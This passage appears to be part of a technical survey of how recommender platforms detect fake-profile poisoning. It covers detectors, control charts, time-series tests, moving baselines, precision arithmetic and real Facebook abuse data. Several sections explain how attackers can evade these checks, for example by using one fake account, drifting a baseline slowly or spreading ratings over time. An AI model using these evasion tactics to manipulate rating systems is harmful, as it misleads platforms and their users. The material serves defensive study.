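Feng and colleagues use the term "high-concealed" for attacks that need few accounts and few ratings, imitate the statistics of genuine users and require little inside knowledge. They tested their detector, STOP, alongside five older ones. The table compares detection rates for four of the six on MovieLens-1M, with 20 fake profiles among 5,950 users and randomly chosen targets:

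| Detector | Random template | Bandwagon template | AUSH | Leg-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DegreeSAD | 100% | 100% | 36.4% | 56.3% |
| *Catch the Black Sheep* | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CNN-BAG | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 93.8% |
| STOP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |

DegreeSAD relies on the popularity of the items in each profile. It caught all the template attacks but missed most of the AUSH profiles, which take their items from real users and so have a natural mix of popular and obscure films. This imitation did not help the attacker much against the other detectors, which use different evidence.

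The detectors still differ in how often they flag genuine users. In the AUSH test, CNN-BAG, which uses a neural network, flagged 2.1% of genuine users, or about 125 people, while catching 19 fakes. STOP flagged about 0.1%, or six people, while catching 20 fakes.

Besides shared items, STOP uses five measures of each account, such as its activity and its average rating of popular items. Its final step defines normal behaviour as a shell between two spheres, treating accounts outside the outer sphere as too unusual and those inside the inner sphere as too typical. This could help against disguises like the one from 2016, whose independent ratings tend to put fake accounts nearer the centre than those of people with real likes and dislikes.

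An earlier step sets aside new, inactive and niche users, on the assumption that attackers imitate representative, active ones. This leaves the detector fewer genuine accounts to examine, but it might also exclude a fake account that looks inactive.

Feng and colleagues also applied STOP to real data from Amazon and two Chinese sites, Dianping and JD. STOP picked out accounts with extreme ratings and reviews that contradicted themselves. Nobody knows which accounts in these datasets are fake, so the findings can give an investigator leads but cannot be used to calculate a detection rate.

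Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also focus on false alarms in *Meet trick with trick*. They report that their detector, METT, lowers the false alarm rate by an average of 17% to 26% compared with competing methods, depending on the type of attack. If these are relative reductions, the largest would lower a rate of 2% to about 1.5%, which would still mean wrongly flagging about 15 in every thousand genuine users.

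### A single fake account

Most detectors look for groups of fake profiles, so an attack that uses only one avoids them by design. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Huang and Li, 2023) presents such an attack and reports promising results. The attack models ten summary statistics of accounts, including RDMA, which detectors also use. It fills the rest of the profile with items that already share users with the target item, so these pairings are not new to the site.

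An attack that uses one fake account produces no correlations among fake accounts to measure. It adds one shared user to each pair of items in the account's profile and barely changes overall accuracy, so a detector can only look for the attack's effect on its target.

Under the item-vector formula, a single rating reveals little. Suppose the model predicts that a group of similar users will rate an item 2, and the fake account rates it 5. If honest ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the fake rating is at most three standard deviations from the prediction. If honest ratings also follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of them would be at least three standard deviations away, or about 270 a day on a platform with 100,000 new ratings daily.

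By the same formula, the fake rating moves the group's forecast by 3/(*n* + 1) points, which is one point if the item has two earlier ratings but only 0.03 points if it has 100. This calculation holds users' vectors fixed and covers only the direct effect, so a more complex recommender may be more vulnerable. Still, it suggests that single-account attacks mainly threaten items with few ratings.

### Language models

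*SemanticShield* (2025) detects fake profiles with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fine-tuned using reinforcement learning that rewards correct detection. Unlike a detector that uses only item numbers, the model can use information about what the items are, so a profile that mixes unrelated products may look suspicious even if each product is popular. The paper reports better detection than existing methods across several kinds of attack.

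An attacker could also use a language model to write profiles whose items make sense together. These profiles would have the coherence that SemanticShield looks for, without being copied from real users. They might still disturb other statistics, because the model could pick famous films without matching how often a particular site's users rate them, and many profiles written from the same instructions could resemble one another. These are guesses, and good results against older attacks do not show how SemanticShield would handle such profiles.

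### Which checks have faced which attacks

In the table below, "tested" means researchers have tried the check, or a very similar one, on this kind of attack in an experiment. "Inferred" means the answer follows from how the attack and the check work. "Unknown" means none of the studies discussed so far settles the question.

The check that the 2016 paper most literally describes has the least evidence behind it. The tests in the co-occurrence column examine shared items rather than correlations between ratings, and Christakopoulou and Banerjee compared eigenvalues only before they turned their profiles into an attack. The item-by-item column looks more promising, but most of its entries rest on the same inference, that a disguise changes the rest of the profile but the attack still has to move the target item.

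| Attack | Correlations between users | Items that occur together | Overall accuracy | Accuracy or vectors item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, no disguise | Tested: PCA removed only part of the effect | Tested: close to chance with five fakes | Tested: mostly small changes | Inferred: the target should stand out |
| Disguised one item at a time (2016) | Unknown | Inferred: visible in a batch of new accounts, not in site-wide figures | Inferred: little change if the attack leaves a light trace | Inferred: the target should stand out |
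| Popular filler items | Tested: PCA missed every fake | Unknown | Unknown | Tested: found every attack |
| Ratings one step below the maximum | Unknown | Inferred: no difference, because the check ignores ratings | Unknown | Tested: item vectors found 86%, with many false alarms |
| Deliberate link between two items (IndirectAD) | Unknown | Tested: weak signal at best | Unknown | Unknown |
| Generated profiles (Leg-UP, DLDA) | Unknown | Tested: STOP found nearly all Leg-UP fakes | Tested: DLDA changed accuracy very little | Inferred: the target should stand out |
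| Copied ratings (AUSH) | Inferred: DegSim misses them, a search for near-duplicates finds them | Tested: STOP found all or nearly all | Unknown | Inferred: the target should stand out |
| One to three fakes | Inferred: little or no group to find | Tested: STOP found all of three fakes or none | Inferred: no visible change | Tested: unreliable on a small dataset |
| Written by a language model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: the target should stand out if the fakes rate it |

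## Using the checks on a live platform

In most experiments on detecting poisoning, researchers add known fakes to a fixed dataset and then look for them. On a live platform, new ratings keep arriving, and the operators do not know whether an attack is under way. They can only compare new data with a baseline, and their choice of baseline largely determines which attacks they find.

### Control charts for items

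Manufacturers use control charts to decide when a process has gone wrong. An engineer measures a product while the process is running well, sets limits above and below the average, and investigates any later measurement outside those limits. Williams (2006), describing joint work with Bhaumik, Mobasher and Burke, applies the same idea to items' average ratings.

The defender picks a group of items with similar popularity and similar average ratings, and sets the limits at

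$$\bar X\pm\frac{A\,\bar S}{c_4(n)\sqrt n}$$

Here $\bar X$ is the group's average rating, $\bar S$ is the typical standard deviation of an item's ratings, and $n$ is the average number of ratings per item. The correction $c_4(n)$ is close to 1 when $n$ is at least 25, and $A$ is usually 3. An item whose average rating falls outside the limits may be under attack.

The tests used MovieLens 100K. In one group, films had about 31 ratings each and an average rating of 2.61. If $\bar S$ is one point, the upper limit for that group is 3.15, and ten fake 5s push a typical film's average past it. In the most popular group, films had about 246 ratings each and an average of 3.82. With the same $\bar S$, the limit is 4.01, and it takes 48 fake 5s to reach it.

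At a poisoning ratio of 3%, or about 28 fakes, the chart detected every attack that promoted films with few ratings or moderately popular films with low average ratings. It often missed small attacks that promoted popular, highly rated films. It detected most attacks that demoted films, regardless of the films' popularity or average rating.

"Few ratings" here still means at least 25, so the chart did not cover new or very obscure films. The test also sorted films into groups before the attack. On a live platform, a film with 31 ratings and an average of 2.61 would rise to about 3.19 after ten fake ratings of 5. If the platform sorted films only after the attack, this one would join the films with averages above 3, where 3.19 is unremarkable.

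A second version of the chart sets the limits at $\bar X\pm C\sigma/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of items in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their averages. With $C$ at 1.96, these limits are meant to contain 95% of honest items, but they are too narrow because dividing by $\sqrt k$ gives the uncertainty of the group's average rather than the spread of individual items. With 50 items, the limits lie only 0.28$\sigma$ from the centre, and if the averages follow a bell curve, about 78% of honest items fall outside. This probably explains why Williams found much lower precision with this version.

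### Comparing an item with its own past

Comparing an item with its own earlier ratings avoids the need for similar items. Williams also describes a test that divides seven months of MovieLens ratings into three-day intervals and assumes that the first two months contain no fakes. It flags a later interval as a possible promotion if its average rating $\bar x_t$ satisfies

$$\bar x_t>\mu+z\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

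$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are now the mean and standard deviation of the item's $n$ trusted ratings, and $z$ sets how strict the test is. A matching lower limit detects demotions.

This test had much lower precision than the control chart, possibly because its formula uses the number of ratings in the item's whole history. The average of a few ratings from three days varies far more than the formula allows for. With 100 trusted ratings, a standard deviation of one point and $z$ at 1.96, the limit is 0.2 points above the mean. The average of four honest ratings would exceed it about 35% of the time. Using the number of ratings in the interval instead would raise the limit to nearly one point above the mean, which would prevent most of these false alarms but miss smaller attacks.

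An alarm from this test identifies the item, the direction of the attack and the days it happened, so an investigator can narrow the search to the accounts that rated the item on those days.

Zhang, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2006), in *Attack detection in time series for recommender systems*, divide an item's history by number of ratings rather than by date. They compute the average and the entropy of each window of consecutive ratings. Entropy measures how mixed the ratings are:

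$$H=-\sum_r p_r\log_2 p_r$$

where $p_r$ is the share of ratings in the window with the value $r$. It is 0 if all the ratings are the same and about 2.32 if the five values are equally common.

Suppose 10% of a film's ratings are 1s, 10% are 2s, 20% are 3s, 30% are 4s and 30% are 5s. The average is 3.6 and the entropy is 2.17. If fake 5s make up half of the ratings in a window, the average rises to 4.3 and the entropy falls to 1.58. Entropy can also rise during an attack. If honest users give a bad film 1s and 2s in equal numbers, the entropy is 1, and it rises to 1.5 when half of the ratings in a window are fake 5s. So a defender has to watch for changes in both directions.

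The best window size depends on the attack. Suppose 25 fake 5s arrive in a row for the film with an average of 3.6, and the windows line up with them as well as possible:

| Ratings per window | Rise in the window's average | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 3.5 |
| 25 | 1.40 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 0.18 | 1.9 |

A window smaller than the attack contains only part of the evidence, and a larger one dilutes that evidence with honest ratings. Zhang and colleagues derive an optimal window size for when the number of fake profiles is known. Because that number is usually unknown, they also propose an algorithm that adjusts the window size as it runs.

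In *Item Anomaly Detection Based on Dynamic Partition for Time Series*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2015) object that this algorithm still has to assume what share of an item's ratings are fake. They also report that it was tested on items with at least 500 ratings. In MovieLens-1M, only 618 of about 3,900 films have that many.

*Detection of Abnormal Item Based on Time Intervals for Recommender Systems* (Gao, Yuan and colleagues, 2014) uses a chi-square test to compare the mix of ratings in different time intervals. The test measures how far the number of 1s, 2s and so on in each interval differs from the number expected if the intervals had the same mix. The 2015 version replaces fixed intervals with ones based on the gaps between ratings, so a sudden burst of ratings tends to get its own interval.

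On MovieLens 100K, the 2015 method caught fewer than 45% of promotions with five fake ratings, more than 70% with ten and more than 80% with 25. It did better on films with at least 20 ratings, catching nearly 80% of promotions at a poisoning ratio of 1% and over 90% at 3%. But 44% of the films in the dataset have fewer than 20 ratings.

The choice of filler items made little difference, because the method uses only the target's ratings. An attacker can still hide by spreading those ratings out over time.

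In most of these tests, the checks wrongly flagged around 6% of normal intervals. If each of the 1,682 films had ten intervals, that would be about 1,000 false alarms.

### When honest ratings change

Honest ratings also change over time, which can cause false alarms. A film's first raters may be fans who were waiting for it, while later ones include people who chose it at random. A Christmas film can receive a burst of ratings every December, and a discount can bring in buyers with different tastes. Comparing each December with the previous one would remove some of these false alarms, but it requires at least a year of data. Gao and colleagues note that an item can start as a fad and become a steady seller, so a window size that suits it at first may not suit it later.

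Lathia, Hailes and Capra (2010), in *Temporal Defences for Robust Recommendations*, measured the effect of natural variation on a moving baseline. Their simplest check tracks the number of ratings per active user each week. If $R_t$ ratings come from $U_t$ users in week $t$, the check raises an alarm when

$$\frac{R_t}{U_t}\ge M+\alpha\,\sigma$$

where $M$ is the baseline, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation so far and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. If there is no alarm, the baseline moves part of the way towards the new value:

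$$M_{\text{new}}=\beta M+(1-\beta)\frac{R_t}{U_t}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the past. In simulations, precision fell as the weekly figures became more variable, but it hardly depended on the size of the attack. Recall was worst when a small attack coincided with high natural variation.

This check works when many fake accounts each submit many ratings. To catch a few very active fakes, Lathia and colleagues monitor the number of high-volume raters and how much they rate. To catch many fakes with few ratings each, they monitor items. An item triggers an alarm if it receives more ratings than average in a week, those ratings are unusually high or low, and their average differs from the item's past average by nearly two stars.

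On Netflix data with simulated attacks, the item check had a recall of about 99% and a precision of about 70% when many fake users rated the same item at once. But the simulated attacks promoted only films with averages of 3 or below, and demoted the rest. Fake 5-star ratings for a film that already averages 3.6 can raise the week's average by at most 1.4 stars, which is too little to trigger the alarm.

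### Slow attacks and poisoned baselines

A platform can stop some sudden attacks by ignoring a new account's ratings until the account returns in a later week, but this does not stop an attacker who comes back. In Lathia and colleagues' tests, ignoring these ratings removed the effect of 100 fake accounts that each rated about 10,000 films within one week.

Spreading an attack over more weeks makes it harder to notice but also weakens it. When 100 fake accounts entered the same number of random ratings over 10, 20, 50 or 100 weeks, the longer attacks disturbed accuracy less. Real users add more ratings during a longer attack, so the fake ones make up a smaller share of the data.

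A moving baseline has the same weakness as comparing consecutive training runs, because an attacker can shift it gradually. Suppose a film's average weekly rating is 3, the alarm goes off at 0.3 points above the baseline, and the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards each new weekly average. An attacker who keeps every week's average 0.25 points above the baseline raises the baseline by 0.025 points a week. After 40 weeks, it has risen by one point without setting off the alarm.

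A fixed baseline of 3 would trigger an alarm in the fourth week. To sustain the slow attack, the attacker also has to raise the share of fake 5s among the film's ratings from 12.5% in the first week to about 61% in the fortieth, so a check on the number of new ratings might reveal the attack. Lathia and colleagues left attackers who gradually change their pace for future work.

The baseline may also contain fake ratings from the start. Suppose a film has 100 honest ratings with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A defender checks new ratings in batches of 20 and raises an alarm if a batch's average is more than three standard errors above the film's average. The limit is then 3.67, and an attacker needs seven fake 5s in a batch to exceed it. If the history already contains 20 fake 5s, its average is 3.33 and its standard deviation is 1.18. The limit rises to 4.12, and the attacker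 can hide 11 fakes in a batch instead of six.

This is hard to avoid for new items, which have few or no trusted ratings. Lathia and colleagues suggest opening a new system to a closed group of trusted users first. For an established platform, a baseline that combines several earlier periods and uses medians instead of averages would limit the influence of any one attack, but it would adapt more slowly to genuine changes.

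### Looking for poison without an earlier baseline

A resampling method published in 2024 uses only the current ratings. It assumes that an attacker registers many accounts within a short time, so that they are close together when the platform lists accounts in order of registration. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the list of accounts into blocks.
2. Leave out one block, train the recommender on the rest and record its forecasts for a fixed set of users.
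3. Repeat this for every block.
4. Compare the sets of forecasts, and look for one that differs from all the others.

If one block contains all the fakes, every model except the one trained without that block learns from them. The model whose forecasts differ from the rest is therefore the one trained on clean data, and the block it left out is the suspicious one. Random samples of users would work less well, because each would contain roughly the same share of fakes.

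In a test with 1,000 MovieLens users and a 10% random attack, one set of forecasts stood out clearly with up to ten blocks. With more than ten, the fake data was spread over several blocks and the difference became less clear. Further tests used data on books and anime.

The attack in these tests was large and concentrated, which suits the method. With a 1% attack, discarding the block that contains the fakes would remove mostly genuine users, as can happen when RONI rejects a batch. If the attacker registers accounts evenly over time, every block has the same share of fakes, and no set of forecasts might stand out. A group of genuine users who join together, such as fans arriving from another site, could also make one block look suspicious. Like RONI, the method needs many training runs, one for each block.

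### Short-term behaviour

The timing and order of an account's actions can also reveal a poisoning attack. *Phase-Dynamic Model of User Interactions for Protecting Recommender Systems from Poisoning Attacks* (Semenov, Mikhav and colleagues, 2026) turns each account's recent activity into a series of numbers to study the rhythm of that activity.

The detector uses delay embedding, which groups values from different times into a single point. For example, if an account's daily click counts are 2, 5, 2, 5 and 2, pairing each day with the next gives the points (2, 5), (5, 2), (2, 5) and (5, 2). The same two points keep recurring, which indicates a regular pattern. Points from a less regular account would be more scattered. The detector combines 15 measures in all, covering this kind of repetition, entropy, frequency and ordinary statistics.

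Semenov and colleagues compared the full set with its parts over ten runs of a simulated targeted attack. PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises precision across detection rates.

| Features | PR-AUC | Fakes caught at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statistics only | 0.723 ± 0.037 | 2.9% ± 0.6 |
| Changes over time only | 0.831 ± 0.011 | 22.0% ± 5.0 |
| All 15 features | 0.872 ± 0.017 | 29.1% ± 4.3 |

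Ordinary statistics did only slightly better than flagging accounts at random, which would catch 1% of the fakes at a 1% false alarm rate. Timing helped considerably, but the full detector still missed about 71% of the fakes. A detector can therefore have a respectable PR-AUC and still perform poorly at the low false alarm rates a platform needs.

Semenov and colleagues recommend the detector as one source of risk scores for auditing and filtering, not as a complete defence. An attacker might learn to imitate genuine users' timing, for example by replaying the timing patterns of real accounts.

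### Why most flagged accounts may be genuine

Precision falls when fakes are rare, and a short formula gives the size of the effect. Let $\pi$ be the share of accounts that are fake, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a platform has one million accounts and 0.1% of them are fake. A detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 800 of the 1,000 fake accounts, but also 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine accounts. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, is about 7%. If an investigator needs five minutes for each flagged account, checking them all takes about 900 hours.

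The false alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate:

| Fake accounts | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Fakes flagged | Genuine users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.01% | 800 | 100 | 89% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |

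Catching every fake would raise precision only from 7% to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of ten would raise it to 44%. At the 2026 behaviour test's detection rate of 29.1% and a false alarm rate of 1%, precision would be just under 3%.

Experiments often avoid this problem by including many fakes. In Williams' control-chart tests, each test film appeared once with an attack and once without, so half the cases were attacks. The same detection and false alarm rates would give much lower precision on a platform where one item in a thousand is under attack.

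Requiring two checks to flag an account can improve precision. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are independent, together they flag 640 fakes and about 100 genuine users, a precision of 86%. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a genuine user with unusual tastes may have low correlations with other users, large prediction errors and an odd choice of items.

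A platform can also start with suspicious items and check only the accounts that rated them recently. If 50 of an item's 200 new raters are fake, the same detector flags 40 fakes and one or two genuine users. This is one practical reason to check items first, although a false alarm about an item means investigators check a group with no fakes.

*Temporal Opinion Spam Detection by Multivariate Indicative Signals* describes a method for product reviews that similarly assigns different roles to different signals. It tracks several signals for each product, monitors one for sudden changes, and then uses the others to work out what happened.

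### Evidence from real abuse

Simulated attacks are convenient because the experimenter knows which accounts are fake. *Attacks and detections in recommender systems*, a survey by Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025), finds that existing defences rarely focus on the real, unlabelled data that platforms have.

Some researchers have collected attacks made by people rather than generated by formulas. *Securing rating aggregation systems using statistical detectors and trust* reports a challenge in which participants submitted unfair ratings, which then served as test data. The proposed defence reduced the effect of these ratings more than existing methods did. However, the participants knew they were taking part in an experiment.

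Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks*, tested PCA on Facebook accounts involved in real abuse. They bought likes from black-market services, at an average of $27 per thousand, to find the accounts that supplied them. They found others through "collusion networks", whose members like one another's pages in exchange for credits. A third group of accounts was probably infected with malware that clicked "like" without the owner's knowledge.

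The detector measured how many likes an account gave each day, what kinds of page it liked, and how that mix changed over time. It learned the main patterns from nearly 12,000 randomly chosen users and flagged accounts whose behaviour fit those patterns poorly.

| Type of account | Accounts tested | Accounts flagged | Share of the group's likes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black market | 3,254 | 91% | 98% |
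| Infected with malware | 1,040 | 16% | 64% |
| Collusion network | 902 | 29% | 91% |

Overall, the detector flagged 66% of these accounts. At the same false alarm rate, a limit on likes per day caught 26%, and a limit on page categories per day caught 49%. The detector missed most of the infected accounts, which mix the owner's normal activity with the attacker's. But the accounts it missed were less active, so it still caught most of the likes.

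Viswanath and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 0.3%, but their detector flagged about 3.3% of the supposedly normal users. They subtracted 3 percentage points because Facebook estimated that roughly 3% of its accounts were fake or otherwise undesirable. The normal users in the test were members of two computing research groups and people in the researchers' own social networks. They may have included fewer fakes than Facebook as a whole, in which case the true false alarm rate was higher than 0.3%.

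The difference between a false alarm rate of 0.3% and one of 3.3% matters a great deal on a live platform. If 3% of one million accounts are fake, a detection rate of 66% gives 19,800 correct flags. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, is 87% at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, but only 38% if the true false alarm rate is 3.3%.

The detector also worked reasonably well with a poisoned baseline. The random users it learned from probably included about 3% abusive accounts. Viswanath and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need more than 30 million accounts to make up that share of Facebook. On a site with 943 users, the number in MovieLens 100K, 28 would be enough. The researchers suggest excluding flagged accounts from later training and using a version of PCA less sensitive to outliers.

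An attacker could avoid detection by using each account less. When Viswanath and colleagues removed likes at random until the detector no longer flagged an account, the typical account could keep only about a third of its likes. This limit raises costs for a black-market service, which earns money by using the same accounts for many customers. It would matter less to someone promoting a single item, who may not need as many actions from each account.

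In a separate test, the researchers paid Facebook to advertise ten pages and examined the users who liked them. The detector flagged 1,867 of these 2,767 users (67%), compared with about 3% of random users. Within four months of the most recent campaigns, Facebook's systems had removed about 85% of all the flagged users' likes, but only 51 of their accounts.

This supports the detector's findings, though less strongly for the black-market, infected and colluding accounts. Facebook removed about half of the likes from those the detector had flagged, compared with 32% from random users. The removals also suggest that when evidence is uncertain, a platform can discard suspicious ratings or clicks without closing the account, which does less harm if the user is genuine.

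Real data also contain honest behaviour that resembles an attack. *Meet trick with trick* found duplicate behaviour among apparently benign users as well as suspicious ones. Searching for near-identical profiles should expose copied accounts, but it could also flag honest users, so a platform would need a further check before removing anyone.

These tests cover likes and ratings in general, and most of the abusers were not trying to evade the detector being tested, so the tests are better evidence about ordinary commercial fraud than about profiles optimised against a particular recommender.

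### Official guidance

In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considers availability poisoning attacks usually detectable from standard performance measures, because they greatly reduce accuracy. NIST still prefers defences that act during training, since monitoring may reveal the damage only after the model is in use.

The guidance describes targeted poisoning as much harder to defend against and emphasises protecting the training data from it. Its recommendations include access controls, checking and cleaning the data, and keeping records of where the data came from. Access controls are of limited use to a recommender that accepts ratings from anyone with an account. Records are more practical, because a platform that stores the time and source of every rating can later remove a suspicious batch and retrain from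 an earlier point.
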